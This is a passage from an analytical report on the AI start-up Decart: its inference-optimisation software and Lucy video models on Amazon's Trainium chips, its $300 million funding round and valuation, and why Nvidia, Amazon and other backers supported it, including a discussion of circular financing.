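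In July 2026, Decart described three further changes in Lucy 2.5:

- It stored numbers in eight or four bits, which made steps limited by arithmetic up to four times faster.
- It skipped the parts of each attention calculation that it judged redundant. Attention takes up most of the time in Lucy's transformer, and Decart says that skipping these parts does not reduce accuracy.
- It fused more of the model's kernels, to reduce trips to HBM and the time spent starting kernels.

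Engineers elsewhere use all of these techniques. Decart offers the skill to apply them together, on three families of chip, within the time limits of live video. Some of the techniques involve changing the model. Decart says that DOS makes "the same model" run faster, but Lucy is fast partly because Decart designed, pruned and retrained it for speed. A customer who wants to keep a finished model unchanged would probably get a smaller gain than Decart gets with its own models.

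### Model FLOPS Utilization

Engineers measure how well a program uses a chip with Model FLOPS Utilization (MFU), the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the calculations the model needs. For video, the formula is:

MFU = (calculations per frame × frames per second) ÷ peak calculations per second

When several chips share the work, the peak is the sum of their individual peaks. Only necessary calculations count toward MFU. If a chip recalculates a result because fetching it from memory would take longer, the repeat keeps the cores busy but does not raise it.

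At 80% MFU, a Trainium3 chip uses about 2.0 of its 2.52 petaflops for useful work. If one chip produced 100 frames a second at that rate, the model could use about 20 trillion operations per frame. At 40% MFU, it would have to use 10 trillion operations per frame or drop to 50 frames a second. These figures are only an illustration, because Decart has not said how many chips or what precision it used. With 16-bit numbers instead of the eight-bit FP8 format, the peak would be half as high or less, and the operations per frame would fall in proportion.

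Higher MFU makes video cheaper because customers pay for chips by the hour, whether or not the cores are busy. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and, at 80% MFU, can generate a customer's video as fast as it plays. An hour of video then costs $3. At 40% MFU, the same video needs two chips and costs $6.

MFU cannot exceed 100%, so keeping the cores busier can cut the cost of running a program already at 40% by at most a factor of 2.5. Further savings have to come from cheaper chips or a model that needs less arithmetic.

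MFU can even fall while the product improves. If pruning halves the calculations needed for each frame, but the smaller pieces fit the chip less well and MFU drops from 80% to 60%, the chip still produces 50% more frames per second. A high MFU is good evidence of skilled engineering, but cost per frame is more useful to a customer who wants cheap video.

### Lucy 2 and the work with Annapurna Labs

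Decart began working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip subsidiary, in 2025. Decart's engineers adapted Lucy to Trainium2 and then to Trainium3, which Amazon launched that December. By then, Lucy was running at up to 40 frames per second on Trainium2, and Decart was aiming for 100 on Trainium3, according to TechBriefly's *Decart partners with AWS to boost real-time video AI capabilities* (2025).

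Orian Leitersdorf, Decart's chief scientist, explained at re:Invent why the chip suited live video. A GPU spreads its calculations over many small processors, each with a little SRAM, while Trainium has a few large cores, each with a large SRAM. Decart could therefore keep Lucy's intermediate results in SRAM for the whole pass and avoid the trips to HBM, which had been one of the main causes of delay. In the three-step array example, this would remove even the two trips that remained after fusion.

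Trainium also has separate circuits for communication, so chips can exchange results while their cores keep calculating. To use these features, Decart wrote kernels in the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), Amazon's low-level programming language for the chip. It found the remaining gaps with Amazon's profiler, a tool that shows what each part of the chip is doing at every moment.

Leitersdorf put the resulting MFU at 80%. In Decart's funding announcement the following May, Nafea Bshara, a vice president at Annapurna Labs, said that Lucy 2 exceeded 80%. Both companies had an interest in a high figure, and neither gave the measurements behind it. The figure is believable, though, partly because Odyssey, another start-up that builds world models, has also reported reaching 80% on Trainium3. Odyssey did so with minimal help from Amazon, according to Ron Diamant, the chip's chief architect.

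Odyssey's success suggests that a good part of the credit Decart gives to DOS belongs to the chip and the kind of arithmetic that video models need. Decart may still have had the harder task. Amazon discusses Odyssey's result mainly in connection with training, where a chip can work on many examples at once, whereas Leitersdorf was describing live video, where the next frame has not arrived yet.

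Decart says it launched Lucy 2 in January 2026. The model uses diffusion alone, without the depth maps and 3D shapes that many visual effects programs rely on. If a person in the video unzips a jacket, Lucy has to draw the cloth separating, based on what it learned from other videos. Decart also proposed using the model to generate training data for robots, since it could turn one recorded demonstration into thousands of variations with different lighting, objects and backgrounds. To reduce delay in the live video, Decart built its own version of WebRTC, the standard technology for video calls in a browser, with less buffering. Network delays could otherwise easily have cancelled out the milliseconds saved on the chip.

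Dean Leitersdorf, the chief executive, also credited Trainium with better pictures. He told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by TechBriefly, that before "the breakthrough" the video turned to noise after 1.5 to 2 seconds, and that Trainium let Decart run a bigger model that did not break down so quickly. His account is hard to reconcile with Decart's claim five months earlier that MirageLSD ran indefinitely on Nvidia chips. He may have been comparing Lucy with a much older model.

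Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, quoted Decart's Leitersdorf as saying that Trainium produced up to four times as many frames as "top GPUs", with twice the cost efficiency, and cut latency from 40 milliseconds to 10. A system that produces four times the frames but only twice the frames per dollar must cost twice as much to run. Amazon sells Trainium as the cheaper option, so Decart probably used more than one Trainium chip for each GPU. Amazon (2025) described the same work as "4x faster inference" at "half the cost of GPUs", which a reader could easily take to mean eight times the value.

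Leitersdorf's latency figures almost exactly match the time between frames at the frame rates he gave CTech, which is 38 milliseconds on a GPU and 10 on Trainium. He was probably quoting that time rather than latency, in which case the fourfold gain in throughput and the fourfold cut in latency are the same result. Decart says elsewhere that Lucy 2 generates frames on Trainium in under 50 milliseconds, which may be closer to the true delay on the chip. A user's wait also includes the camera, the network and the screen, and GeekRadar notes that Decart's published result does not cover the full delay.

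### The claims for DOS 2.0

Decart launched DOS 2.0 on 18 May 2026, the day it announced the round. The table lists the main claims from the announcement and the product page.

| Claim | Compared with | What Decart does not state |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,600 tokens per second for AI agents | an industry average of around 200 | the model, the chip and the number of users |
| Up to 100 full-HD frames per second | nothing | the model and the number of chips |
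| More than 100 times better cost efficiency | nothing | the task and the starting cost |
| Live AI 8 times faster | "any comparable system on equivalent hardware" | which systems it tested |
| 8 times as many tokens per second on TPUs | a "baseline" | the model and the baseline |
| 30 times as many frames per second on Trainium | a "baseline" | the model and the baseline |

The claim about tokens is the easiest to check against other companies' figures. Decart's product page lists a speed of 1,500 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Nvidia has published results for the same model on a system with eight of its Blackwell GPUs, and names the software and the set of coding questions it used. Its fastest range was 500 to 600 tokens per second per user. Decart's figure is about two and a half to three times as high, which agrees with its more modest claim of "up to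 3×" over leading systems. The comparison is rough, because Decart may have used different hardware or served fewer people at once.

An average of 200 tokens per second is low for gpt-oss-120b. The model requires less work per token than the largest open-weight models, so it can generate text faster. Crusoe, a cloud company, reached 430 tokens per second with the much larger Kimi models after a lot of tuning, including a single custom kernel that added about 40 tokens per second. If the industry average includes models as large as Kimi, part of Decart's eightfold lead comes from the choice of model.

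The hundredfold saving is possible if the starting point is inefficient enough. Yin's method of distillation cut the number of noise-removal steps from 50 to 4, a factor of 12.5. Four-bit numbers can speed up some of the arithmetic fourfold, and raising MFU from 40% to 80% doubles the useful output. Together, these gains multiply to 100. Real savings would be smaller because only some of a model's steps benefit from four-bit numbers. More importantly, Decart's competitors can also distil their models and use numbers with fewer bits. Compared with a competitor that had already done both, Decart would have only the twofold gain from higher MFU.

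A fair test of DOS would compare it with the best free software for the same chips, using the same model, precision, inputs and number of users. It would also need to compare the quality of the output, since pruning and lower precision can both reduce it. A fair test of Trainium against Nvidia would instead run each chip with the software that suits it best, on the same budget.

For live video, GeekRadar recommends that customers test at their own camera's resolution, hold the picture quality constant, count the frames that arrive too late during a busy scene, and then work out the cost of the frames that arrived on time. Counting late frames matters because an average can hide them. A system could average 100 frames per second and still freeze for a tenth of a second every few seconds, which a viewer would notice.

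Any such result would also need a date, because a lead over the software available at the time could disappear within months. Nvidia says software changes alone cut the cost of running the DeepSeek V4 model on its Blackwell chips by up to five times in a month.

### Moving a model between chips

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that hides most of the differences between chips. The kernels underneath are harder to move from one type of chip to another. A kernel written for a GPU divides the work into pieces for many small processors. On Trainium, those pieces would leave most of the large SRAM empty, so an engineer has to plan the calculation again. The best way to divide a model among several chips also changes, because the chips are connected differently.

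A model can also give different answers after the move. When a program converts 300 to an eight-bit integer, which holds values from −128 to 127, PyTorch wraps around and returns 44. Amazon's compiler returned the maximum, 127, until a release in October 2026 made it match PyTorch (AWS, 2026). The same release changed the default eight-bit format in one of Amazon's matrix kernels, which alters the results without an error message. An engineer who checks only that the model runs, and runs fast, would miss such differences. In live video, where each frame feeds into the next, even small differences could build up.

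Decart estimated that the move takes a few weeks even with DOS, SiliconANGLE reported. That is a long time for software working alone, so engineers probably still do much of the tuning by hand. This would help explain why Amazon wanted to hire Decart's team as well as buy DOS.

Amazon was meanwhile improving its own free tools. In December 2025, Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) judged in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that the company had long been behind in AI but was rapidly becoming competitive. AWS says it offers a library of ready-made kernels with their source code, and an open-source compiler for NKI. On 30 April 2026, it released open-source agents that help AI coding assistants write Trainium kernels and find what slows them down (AWS, 2026). Eight days after the launch of DOS 2.0, it added 22 kernels and more tools for moving models to Trainium and checking that they still work (AWS, 2026).

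In July, Amazon released a new version of vLLM for Trainium. An update in August increased its throughput on OpenAI's open-weight models by up to 50%, and the October release multiplied it by up to 2.5. If both maximums apply to the same set-up, Amazon's free software became 3.75 times as fast in three months. A test version of TorchNeuron, which lets developers run their existing PyTorch code on Trainium, also came out in October. By November, SGLang was available for the chip too.

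Nvidia has the most mature tools, including the open-source TensorRT-LLM, and Google provides its own compiler for the TPU. Both companies have little reason to help customers switch to other chips. vLLM and SGLang are more neutral, but their speed on any chip depends heavily on the kernels written for that chip. Decart's advantage is that it tunes for Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips.

Other start-ups sell similar software. Modular offers one software layer for GPUs, CPUs and other AI chips, and had raised $380 million by September 2025, according to Contrary Research. Gimlet Labs' platform moves models between chips without the developer writing any code, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Decart emphasizes extreme speed more than either company does.

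Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, provides the clearest evidence of what private tuning can add to good free software. Nvidia reports that Baseten used TensorRT-LLM to run a version of DeepSeek V4, then got up to 50% more tokens per second with its own optimisations. That is far less than an eightfold or hundredfold gain, but if each chip produced 50% more, a company that spends $100 million a year on chips could do the same work for about $67 million. For a cloud provider that spends many billions, even a gain of a few per cent would pay for a large team of engineers.

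## May 2026: the $300 million round

Decart announced the round on 18 May 2026, seven weeks after the news leaked. On 31 March, the Israeli business daily Globes reported in *Nvidia invests about $100m in Israel AI co Decart* that Decart had completed a round of several hundred million dollars, with Nvidia and Radical Ventures among the investors.

### Who put in the money

Radical Ventures led the round. The other new investors Decart named were Nvidia, the American investment firms Atreides Management and Valor Equity Partners, and the venture arms of Adobe, Toyota and eBay. Existing investors Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Zeev Ventures also took part. Decart did not list Aleph, the Israeli fund that joined in August 2025.

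Decart also named individual backers, including Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI; Michael Eisner, a former chief executive of Disney; the gaming investor Moritz Baier-Lentz; and "the Nintendo family". The family are the Yamauchis, who founded Nintendo and invested through their family office, Yamauchi-No.10, according to InvestGame's *Decart Raises $300m Series B at ~$4B Valuation* (2026). It is unclear from Decart's wording whether these backers bought shares in May or earlier, because its list of participants in the round contains only firms. CTech's *Nvidia backs Israeli AI unicorn Decart in $300 million funding round* places all four in the May round.

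Decart did not publish how much each investor paid. The only figure in the press is the $100 million that Globes reported for Nvidia in March. If that is right, Nvidia supplied a third of the money, and Radical and the other investors supplied the remaining $200 million. ActuIA's *Why Nvidia is Betting on Decart* mistakenly credits Nvidia with the full $300 million in its summary.

The May round and the three earlier rounds total $453 million (21 + 32 + 100 + 300), which agrees with Decart's figure of "over $450 million". The May round was almost twice as large as the other three combined.

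### Whether Amazon invested

Several news outlets listed Amazon as an investor. Israel National News' *Israeli startup Decart raises $300 million in funding round* described the round as "backed by NVIDIA and Amazon". Verdict, a British business site, named Amazon first among the investors.

Decart's announcement lists the round's investors twice, and Amazon is in neither list. The announcement calls Amazon a strategic customer. Readers could easily mistake Amazon for an investor because the title refers to tech leaders who back the company "as both customers and investors", and the paragraph about the investors mentions Amazon first, in the sentence before the list.

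Other evidence also suggests that Amazon was not an investor. Jacobs, who led the deal for Radical, called Amazon "an early anchor API customer", meaning that it paid to connect its own software to Decart's models. In August, Bloomberg's *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion* (Doan, Gould and colleagues, 2026) listed the main investors and did not include Amazon. A later version of the Verdict article no longer lists Amazon as an investor, only as a strategic partner.

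Amazon almost certainly bought no shares in this round. It could have received warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price), as large customers sometimes do. There is no sign of any, but Decart has not published its commercial agreement with Amazon Web Services.

If Amazon had owned part of Decart before the purchase in November, it would have had a claim on some of the money it was paying.

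### Where the $4 billion comes from

Decart did not give a valuation in its announcement. Doan and colleagues and Globes' *Decart raises $300m including Nvidia investment* (2026) both attribute the reported figure to the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg put it at "almost $4 billion", and Globes rounded it to $4 billion. CTech called the figure an estimate, and ActuIA noted that the parties had not confirmed it.

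bne IntelliNews' *Israel's Decart secures $300mn in funding following Nvidia and Amazon deals* (2026) instead attributes the valuation to a filing in Tel Aviv on 19 May. Globes had published the Journal's figure the day before, so the filing, if there was one, cannot have been the original source.

The best confirmation is Radical Ventures' portfolio page, which gives the same figure. As lead investor, Radical would know the price. Jacobs also recommended the Journal's article to his readers, which he is unlikely to have done if it had got the valuation badly wrong.

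Globes had reported a valuation of $4.5 billion in March, but in May it reported $4 billion. The difference between pre-money and post-money valuations doesn't explain the gap, because adding the $300 million raised to $4 billion gives only $4.3 billion. Either the terms changed before May or the newspaper's source was wrong.

### What $300 million bought

InvestGame describes the $4 billion valuation as post-money, which is how investors usually quote valuations. Radical does not specify whether the figure is pre-money or post-money. The table shows what each reading would mean, assuming the $3.1 billion valuation from August 2025 was post-money.

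| | If $4 billion is post-money | If $4 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $3.7 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Value after the new money | $4.0 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Rise since August 2025 | 19% | 29% |

The last row compares the value after the August round with the value just before the May round, which excludes the cash raised in May. Many reports compare $4 billion with $3.1 billion, which implies a rise of 29%. If the $4 billion is post-money, however, a third of that $900 million increase is the $300 million raised in the round.

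An investor who put $10 million into Decart in August 2025 would have held shares worth about $11.9 million if the $4 billion valuation was post-money, or $12.9 million if it was pre-money. Both amounts assume that Decart issued no other shares in the meantime. If it issued some to staff, each existing share gained a little less. The reported "almost $4 billion" may also mean a slightly lower figure. At $3.9 billion post-money, the new investors would have bought 7.7% of the company, and the earlier investor's shares would have risen 16% in value.

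InvestGame correctly calculates that Decart's valuation rose about eightfold in the 17 months after its Series A round of December 2024, but most of the increase came early. By the method used in the table, the valuation rose sixfold in less than eight months, up to August 2025, and then by 19 to 29% over the next nine months or just over.

According to Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026), the three founders together still held about 64% of the shares in November, and employees brought the total to about 70%. Outside investors held the remaining 30% or so.

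The published figures for the four rounds suggest a slightly larger share for investors. If every valuation is post-money, the first three rounds left the original owners with about 72% of the company, and the May round reduced that to 66%, leaving investors with about 34%. Rounded valuations could explain the difference, as could shares that Decart issued to staff, which would have reduced the investors' percentage.

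Decart's founders still owned 64% of the company after raising $453 million, an unusually large share. They kept that much because the company raised most of the money at high valuations. The May round brought in 14 times as much as the seed round, for a stake about a third the size. If each share carried one vote, the founders could outvote all their investors combined. But preferred shareholders often negotiate a veto over a sale of the company, and Decart has not disclosed whether its investors have one.

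### Radical Ventures and its growth fund

Radical Ventures is a Toronto-based investment firm that specialises in AI. BetaKit's *Radical Ventures holds $650-million USD final close for new early-stage AI fund* lists the language model developer Cohere, the autonomous driving company Waabi, and the quantum computing company Xanadu among the firm's investments.

Hemmadi (2026) noted in *Decart’s US$300M fundraise is the latest big AI bet* that Radical had also backed a company in each of Decart's two lines of business. World Labs develops world models. CentML, which Nvidia had since bought, made software that helped AI models run more efficiently, work similar to that of DOS. Radical therefore had some experience of judging both kinds of technology. Jacobs called Decart's technical team one of the most extraordinary his firm had ever seen.

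A venture firm invests mainly other people's money, which it raises in separate funds. Radical bought its Decart shares with money from a fund of nearly $800 million, then its largest, which it launched in August 2024 to invest only in AI companies past their early stages. The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests Canadians' public pension contributions, committed $75 million, according to The Logic's *Radical Ventures raises almost US$800M for growth fund*. Radical's other backers include the bank TD and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, but BetaKit does not specify which of them invested in this fund.

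A $100 million investment by Radical would have put about an eighth of the fund at risk in a single company. If Nvidia did invest $100 million, Radical must have invested less than $200 million, because eight other firms also took part.

Hemmadi, using PitchBook data, ranked the round as the second largest Radical had led or co-led, after Cohere's $600 million financing in September 2025. It was the largest Radical had led alone. The ranking counts all the money in each round, so it doesn't show whether Decart was also one of Radical's largest investments. Radical declined to comment on it.

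Two larger rounds led by Radical have since moved Decart's round down to fourth place at best. On 4 June, less than three weeks after Decart's announcement, Radical led a $400 million round for the robotics start-up Generalist AI, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). In December, Radical and Khosla Ventures led a $1.2 billion seed round for Discovery Loop, a company founded by the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026).

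Radical has begun raising a bigger fund, the Breakouts Fund, for late-stage deals. On 15 September, Radical Ventures (2026) announced the fund's first close, meaning that a first group of investors had committed money, and called the fund the largest venture capital fund in Canadian history. These investors committed more than $1 billion and included some of Canada's largest pension investors, according to *Radical Ventures lands $1bn-plus first close for late-stage AI fund* (Didymus, 2026).

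### What Decart planned to do with the money

Decart said it would use the money to expand its infrastructure platform, sell to more large companies through partners around the world, and develop its world models faster. These plans cover nearly everything the company does, and Decart did not say how much it would spend on each.

Decart had just over 90 employees in March, according to Globes. If each cost $400,000 a year, $300 million would cover them all for about eight years. Computing could use up the money much faster. Renting 17,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each would cost about $300 million in a year.

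Training was probably one of the larger planned expenses. Dean Leitersdorf told Bloomberg in July that Decart trained its AI on text and millions of hours of video. By August 2025, Decart had spent so little of its earlier funding that it may still have had well over $100 million when it raised the new round. The founders seem to have raised the money to grow faster, not because they were running out.

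### What Decart did not disclose

Decart said it was earning "significant revenue" by licensing DOS to cloud providers, AI laboratories and "the industry's largest hyperscalers", the companies with the biggest networks of data centres. It gave no amount, and The Next Web's *Decart raises $300M to put a real-time world model* pointed out that the company did not name the hyperscalers either.

Without a revenue figure, outsiders cannot tell how expensive the shares were. Leitersdorf had spoken of tens of millions of dollars in revenue in 2025. If revenue was $50 million a year by May 2026, investors valued Decart at 80 times its revenue, and if it was $200 million, they valued it at 20 times. A multiple of 80 would require a great deal of future growth, while 20 would be much easier to justify for a fast-growing company.

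There are only a handful of hyperscalers, and if one of them provided most of the DOS revenue, Decart could lose much of its income when that contract ended. Amazon was the obvious candidate, but neither Decart nor Jacobs said whether Amazon licensed DOS or paid only for the video models. Some of Decart's revenue also came from eBay, which was an investor in the company.

Decart also kept the terms of the shares private. If the May investors have an ordinary liquidation preference and the $4 billion is post-money, the preference would matter only in a sale of the company for less than $4 billion.

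It is also unclear whether all $300 million went to Decart. In some late rounds, investors use part of the money to buy shares from founders or employees. If the new investors had spent $50 million of the May round this way, they would still have owned 7.5% of a $4 billion company, but Decart would have received only $250 million.

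## Why Nvidia and other companies backed Decart

Nvidia gets more than 90% of its revenue from data centres, and many customers stay with it because they have written their software for its chips. Decart's DOS makes it easier for them to move to Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPU. Yet Nvidia reportedly invested about $100 million in Decart. The Next Web pointed out that this made Nvidia a part-owner of a business that also served as a public showcase for two rival chips.

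DOS can also bring customers to Nvidia, but the company with the most customers has the most to lose when switching gets easier. If Nvidia has 80 of every 100 customers and better software leads one in ten to change supplier, Nvidia would lose eight customers and gain two.

### What Nvidia stood to gain

Decart's announcement of the round quotes executives from Amazon and Radical Ventures but nobody from Nvidia. It says, without attributing the statement to anyone, that Nvidia's investment supports Decart's "vertically integrated approach", meaning that Decart develops its models together with the software that runs them. This explanation is too vague to show why Nvidia would back software that also helps its rivals.

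Nvidia's managers have explained their investments in general more clearly than their investment in Decart. On an earnings call in November 2025, they said that stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were meant to deepen technical relationships, spread the use of CUDA and earn strong returns, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then chief executive, also stressed the importance of running all the top AI models on Nvidia chips. Both statements concern much larger companies than Decart, so applying them to Decart is an inference, though a reasonable one.

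The best-supported reason for Nvidia's investment is that live AI video could increase demand for its chips. Globes linked the investment to the Comcast trial, in which Lucy ran on Nvidia hardware inside the cable company's network. To offer live AI video, cable companies would need chips in many places close to their customers.

DOS also reduces the number of chips each stream needs, which could hurt Nvidia's sales. The effect depends on how much more video people buy when it gets cheaper. If halving the cost triples the hours of video, chip use rises by half, but if hours rise by only 50%, chip use falls by a quarter.

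Nvidia may also have wanted early knowledge of Decart's work. Engineers who run the same model on three kinds of chip learn where each one is faster, although contracts with Amazon and Google may have prevented Decart from sharing much of this. Globes noted that Nvidia had already bought several Israeli companies that made AI models run faster, and saw the investment as continuing that strategy. A small stake could have let Nvidia get to know the team before deciding whether to buy the company, though all of these motives are inferred.

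The case that Nvidia invested to gain influence over Decart is weaker. ActuIA raised the hypothesis that Nvidia was building a "defensive portfolio" of companies that could help its competitors, but thought this fitted poorly with Nvidia's habit of backing companies that buy its products. At a valuation of $4 billion, $100 million would buy only 2.5% of Decart, while the founders held about 64%. Nvidia apparently had no seat on the board. Despite Nvidia's stake, Amazon agreed to buy DOS six months later.

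Nvidia presumably hoped for a profit too, but $100 million was a tiny sum by its standards. Its revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter in which Decart announced the round, so it took in that much in a little over two hours. If the stake had grown tenfold, the $900 million gain would have equalled about 1.5% of Nvidia's profit for that quarter.

Nvidia makes so many investments that it may not have had a special plan for Decart. It joined about 67 venture rounds in 2025, and its venture arm, NVentures, made 30 more deals, according to PitchBook figures cited by ActuIA. *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) puts the total since 2023 at 293 deals or more. Nvidia also invested in Decart's competitor World Labs in February 2026.

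Nvidia most likely saw the investment as a cheap way to stay close to a very skilled team and make sure it kept tuning its software for Nvidia chips. Refusing to invest would have done little to protect Nvidia from rival chips. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were all developing their own, as Mills (2026) noted in *Nvidia almighty*, and Decart had other investors willing to pay for its work on some of them.

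### How circular financing works

Critics have called many of Nvidia's investments circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to a customer who spends it on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker buys $100 million of new shares in a start-up, and the start-up spends $80 million of that money on the chip maker's chips. If the chips cost $20 million to make, the chip maker's gross margin is 75%, about the same as Nvidia's.

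| Step | Chip maker's cash | Start-up's cash |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker buys shares | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| The start-up buys chips | +$80 million | −$80 million |
| The chip maker pays to make the chips | −$20 million | no change |
| Total | −$40 million | +$20 million |

The chip maker now owns shares priced at $100 million, but has only $40 million less cash than before. It also reports $80 million in revenue and $60 million in gross profit. Anyone who looked only at its sales would think demand for its chips was growing without its help.

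The start-up receives real chips and may put them to good use. The arrangement can last if the start-up's customers pay it enough. If they pay $120 million over the life of the chips, for example, the start-up can buy the next batch with its own income. If they pay only $30 million, it will need another investment or have to stop ordering. The chip maker could then lose both a customer and much of the value of its shares in the start-up at the same time.

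The money often returns to Nvidia through a cloud company. For example, Nvidia owns 10% of CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. A start-up might use money from Nvidia to rent those chips, and CoreWeave might then use the rent to buy more of them.

### Nvidia's investments and the argument about them

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This is the best available figure for its investments in AI companies in 2026, although it may include a few companies outside AI. Decart's reported $100 million would be about $1 in every $580 of that total. By far the largest commitment was $30 billion to OpenAI in February.

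Larger totals in the press include more than Nvidia's own spending. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) gives the value of everything Nvidia held on 26 July, including gains on earlier purchases. Nvidia's stake in Intel, for example, cost $5 billion and was worth $30 billion by the end of June. Mills cites a PitchBook total of more than $750 billion, but this also counts financing deals and partnerships, so it doesn't show how much Nvidia itself has spent.

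Goldman Sachs and Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, have warned about these deals. Critics fear that the deals distort demand, encourage bad investments, and will deepen the losses if AI fails to pay off, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *صفقات "إنفيديا" الضخمة تعيد شبح التمويل الدائري إلى قطاع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because a slump in AI would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in customers. He added that a cynic could say Nvidia was generating its own demand.

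Huang replied in August that the investments would bring "tremendous returns" and that "the risk is low". Colette Kress, the finance chief and now also interim chief executive, has called the arrangement a flywheel, in which investment helps the industry grow and so increases demand for chips. In November she said that Nvidia was proud of supporting the industry and would remain disciplined. She also said it would look closely at a customer's finances and plans before helping to pay for its data centre.

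Nvidia's purchases of shares in other companies cannot explain most of its sales. Its revenue was $212 billion in the last six of those nine months. Even if all $58.1 billion had come back as chip orders, it would have been less than 28% of that revenue, and a smaller share of revenue for the full nine months. Some of the money also went to companies that buy few or no Nvidia chips.

This estimate excludes Nvidia's less direct support. Nvidia had also guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for one data centre project in Ohio. A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing at first but lets a customer borrow and build more. Nvidia's backing may also persuade others to invest in the same customers. The critics' case is therefore stronger for future demand, which depends partly on these projects, than for past chip sales.

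The returns so far are mixed. The Intel stake supports Huang's claim, but Nvidia's shareholdings as a whole made a net gain of only $1.8 billion in the quarter to October, after a $1 billion loss on private holdings. About half the portfolio is in private companies, whose value depends on what investors pay in the next funding round. Nvidia could not sell those shares quickly in a slump.

### Whether Decart had to buy Nvidia chips

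There is no evidence that Decart promised to buy Nvidia chips in return for the investment. The Next Web reports that in Nvidia's smaller deals, the company receiving the money often also signs a long-term commitment to use GPUs, but it does not report such a commitment from Decart. ActuIA notes that several of Nvidia's 2025 deals included hardware purchases, and that the published terms of Decart's round do not include any. The full contracts are private, so a commitment is still possible.

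Circular financing, in which Nvidia invests in companies that then buy its chips, is a poor explanation for this investment, although it is a serious question for Nvidia's investments as a whole. Some of the money from the round probably went to Nvidia, because Decart used its GPUs. But Decart would have needed chips whoever invested in it, and by August 2025 its revenue from efficiency software already covered its GPU spending. Even if Decart had spent all of Nvidia's reported $100 million on Nvidia chips, the order would have been too small to matter to Nvidia.

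### What Amazon gained as a customer

Amazon apparently got much of what a strategic investor wants without buying shares. In its May announcement, Decart described a commercial agreement with AWS and a joint effort to sell its video models to AWS customers in media, shopping, advertising and robotics. The companies did not disclose the agreement's price or length, or whether it restricted Decart's work with other cloud providers.

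A joint sales effort can benefit both AWS and Decart. A clothing retailer that already rents computers from AWS could add Lucy to its website, and Decart would have reached that customer without a large sales team of its own. At one cent per second, 1,000 hours of virtual fittings would bring in $36,000. If the model ran on Trainium, part of that would go to AWS for the use of its chips.

Decart also gave Amazon a demanding test of its Trainium chips. Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs praised Decart for being among the first to optimise for Trainium3 and for adopting Amazon's newest software libraries. Early users like Decart find faults and missing features before most customers encounter them, and their success helps Amazon advertise the chips.

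What Amazon learns from such customers may influence its later chips. Amazon (2026) says in *Inside a decade of Amazon chip design* that it designs chips using data from its own and its customers' real workloads rather than benchmarks. InvestGame calls Amazon Decart's "chip co-design partner", but in its own account, Decart says it adapted its model to Trainium and does not mention Amazon changing the chip in return.

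Amazon most needed software that would make Trainium competitive with Nvidia's GPUs, because inefficient software could cancel out Trainium's lower price. Amazon's free tools could get existing code running on the chip, but GeekRadar points out that making it run fast is a separate problem. Decart specialised in solving that problem.

This need will probably grow. *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell Trainium for use outside its own data centres. Inside AWS, Amazon maintains the machines and can fix many problems itself. Outside buyers would have to do more of this work, so they would be less likely to choose Trainium if its software were hard to use.

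A commercial agreement gave Amazon access to some of Decart's expertise but did not stop Decart from doing the same work for Nvidia and Google. Amazon later bought DOS, which suggests that it wanted more control over the software and engineers than a customer normally has.

### Toyota, eBay, Adobe and the entertainment investors

Toyota, eBay and Adobe invested through their venture arms, which often invest small sums in young companies whose technology might be useful to the parent company. Such an investment does not mean the parent has decided to use the product. Decart wrote that each investor brought "a different lens" but did not explain what each one wanted.

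Toyota's investment has the clearest link to a product. Chris Abshire, an investment director at Toyota Ventures, publicly confirmed the firm's participation. According to ActuIA, the firm's statement describes Oasis as an engine for real-time simulation. A car maker could use a simulator to test driving software in dangerous situations, such as a child running into the road, without putting anyone at risk. It could also train factory robots before installing them. Oasis 3, the version Decart designed for this kind of work, had not come out when Toyota invested, so the firm was investing mainly in the team and its plans.

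The obvious use for eBay, which was also a Decart customer, is virtual fitting. In principle, a buyer could see themselves in a second-hand coat using only the seller's photograph. This might reduce returns, although even a convincing picture would not show whether the coat fits.

Adobe sells software for editing pictures and video, so Lucy could become a useful feature in its programs or a cheaper alternative to some of them. A small stake would make sense in either case. Decart says it has partners and customers in "creative tools" but does not name Adobe among them, so this motive is an inference.

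The entertainment investors invested as individuals or families. Michael Eisner no longer runs Disney, and the Yamauchi family office is not part of Nintendo, so their backing is weak evidence that Disney or Nintendo planned to use Decart's models. But The Next Web saw a match between these investors and the markets Decart hoped to reach. Lucy could change the look of a live show or a game, and Eisner and the gaming investor Moritz Baier-Lentz could presumably introduce Decart to people who make them.

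### Rivals and customers among the backers

The mix of backers helped Decart present DOS as neutral among chipmakers. Nvidia's customers could see that Nvidia had invested, and companies considering Trainium could see that Amazon's chip designers praised Decart's work. The investors also gave Decart contacts in several industries, which was useful for a company of about 90 people.

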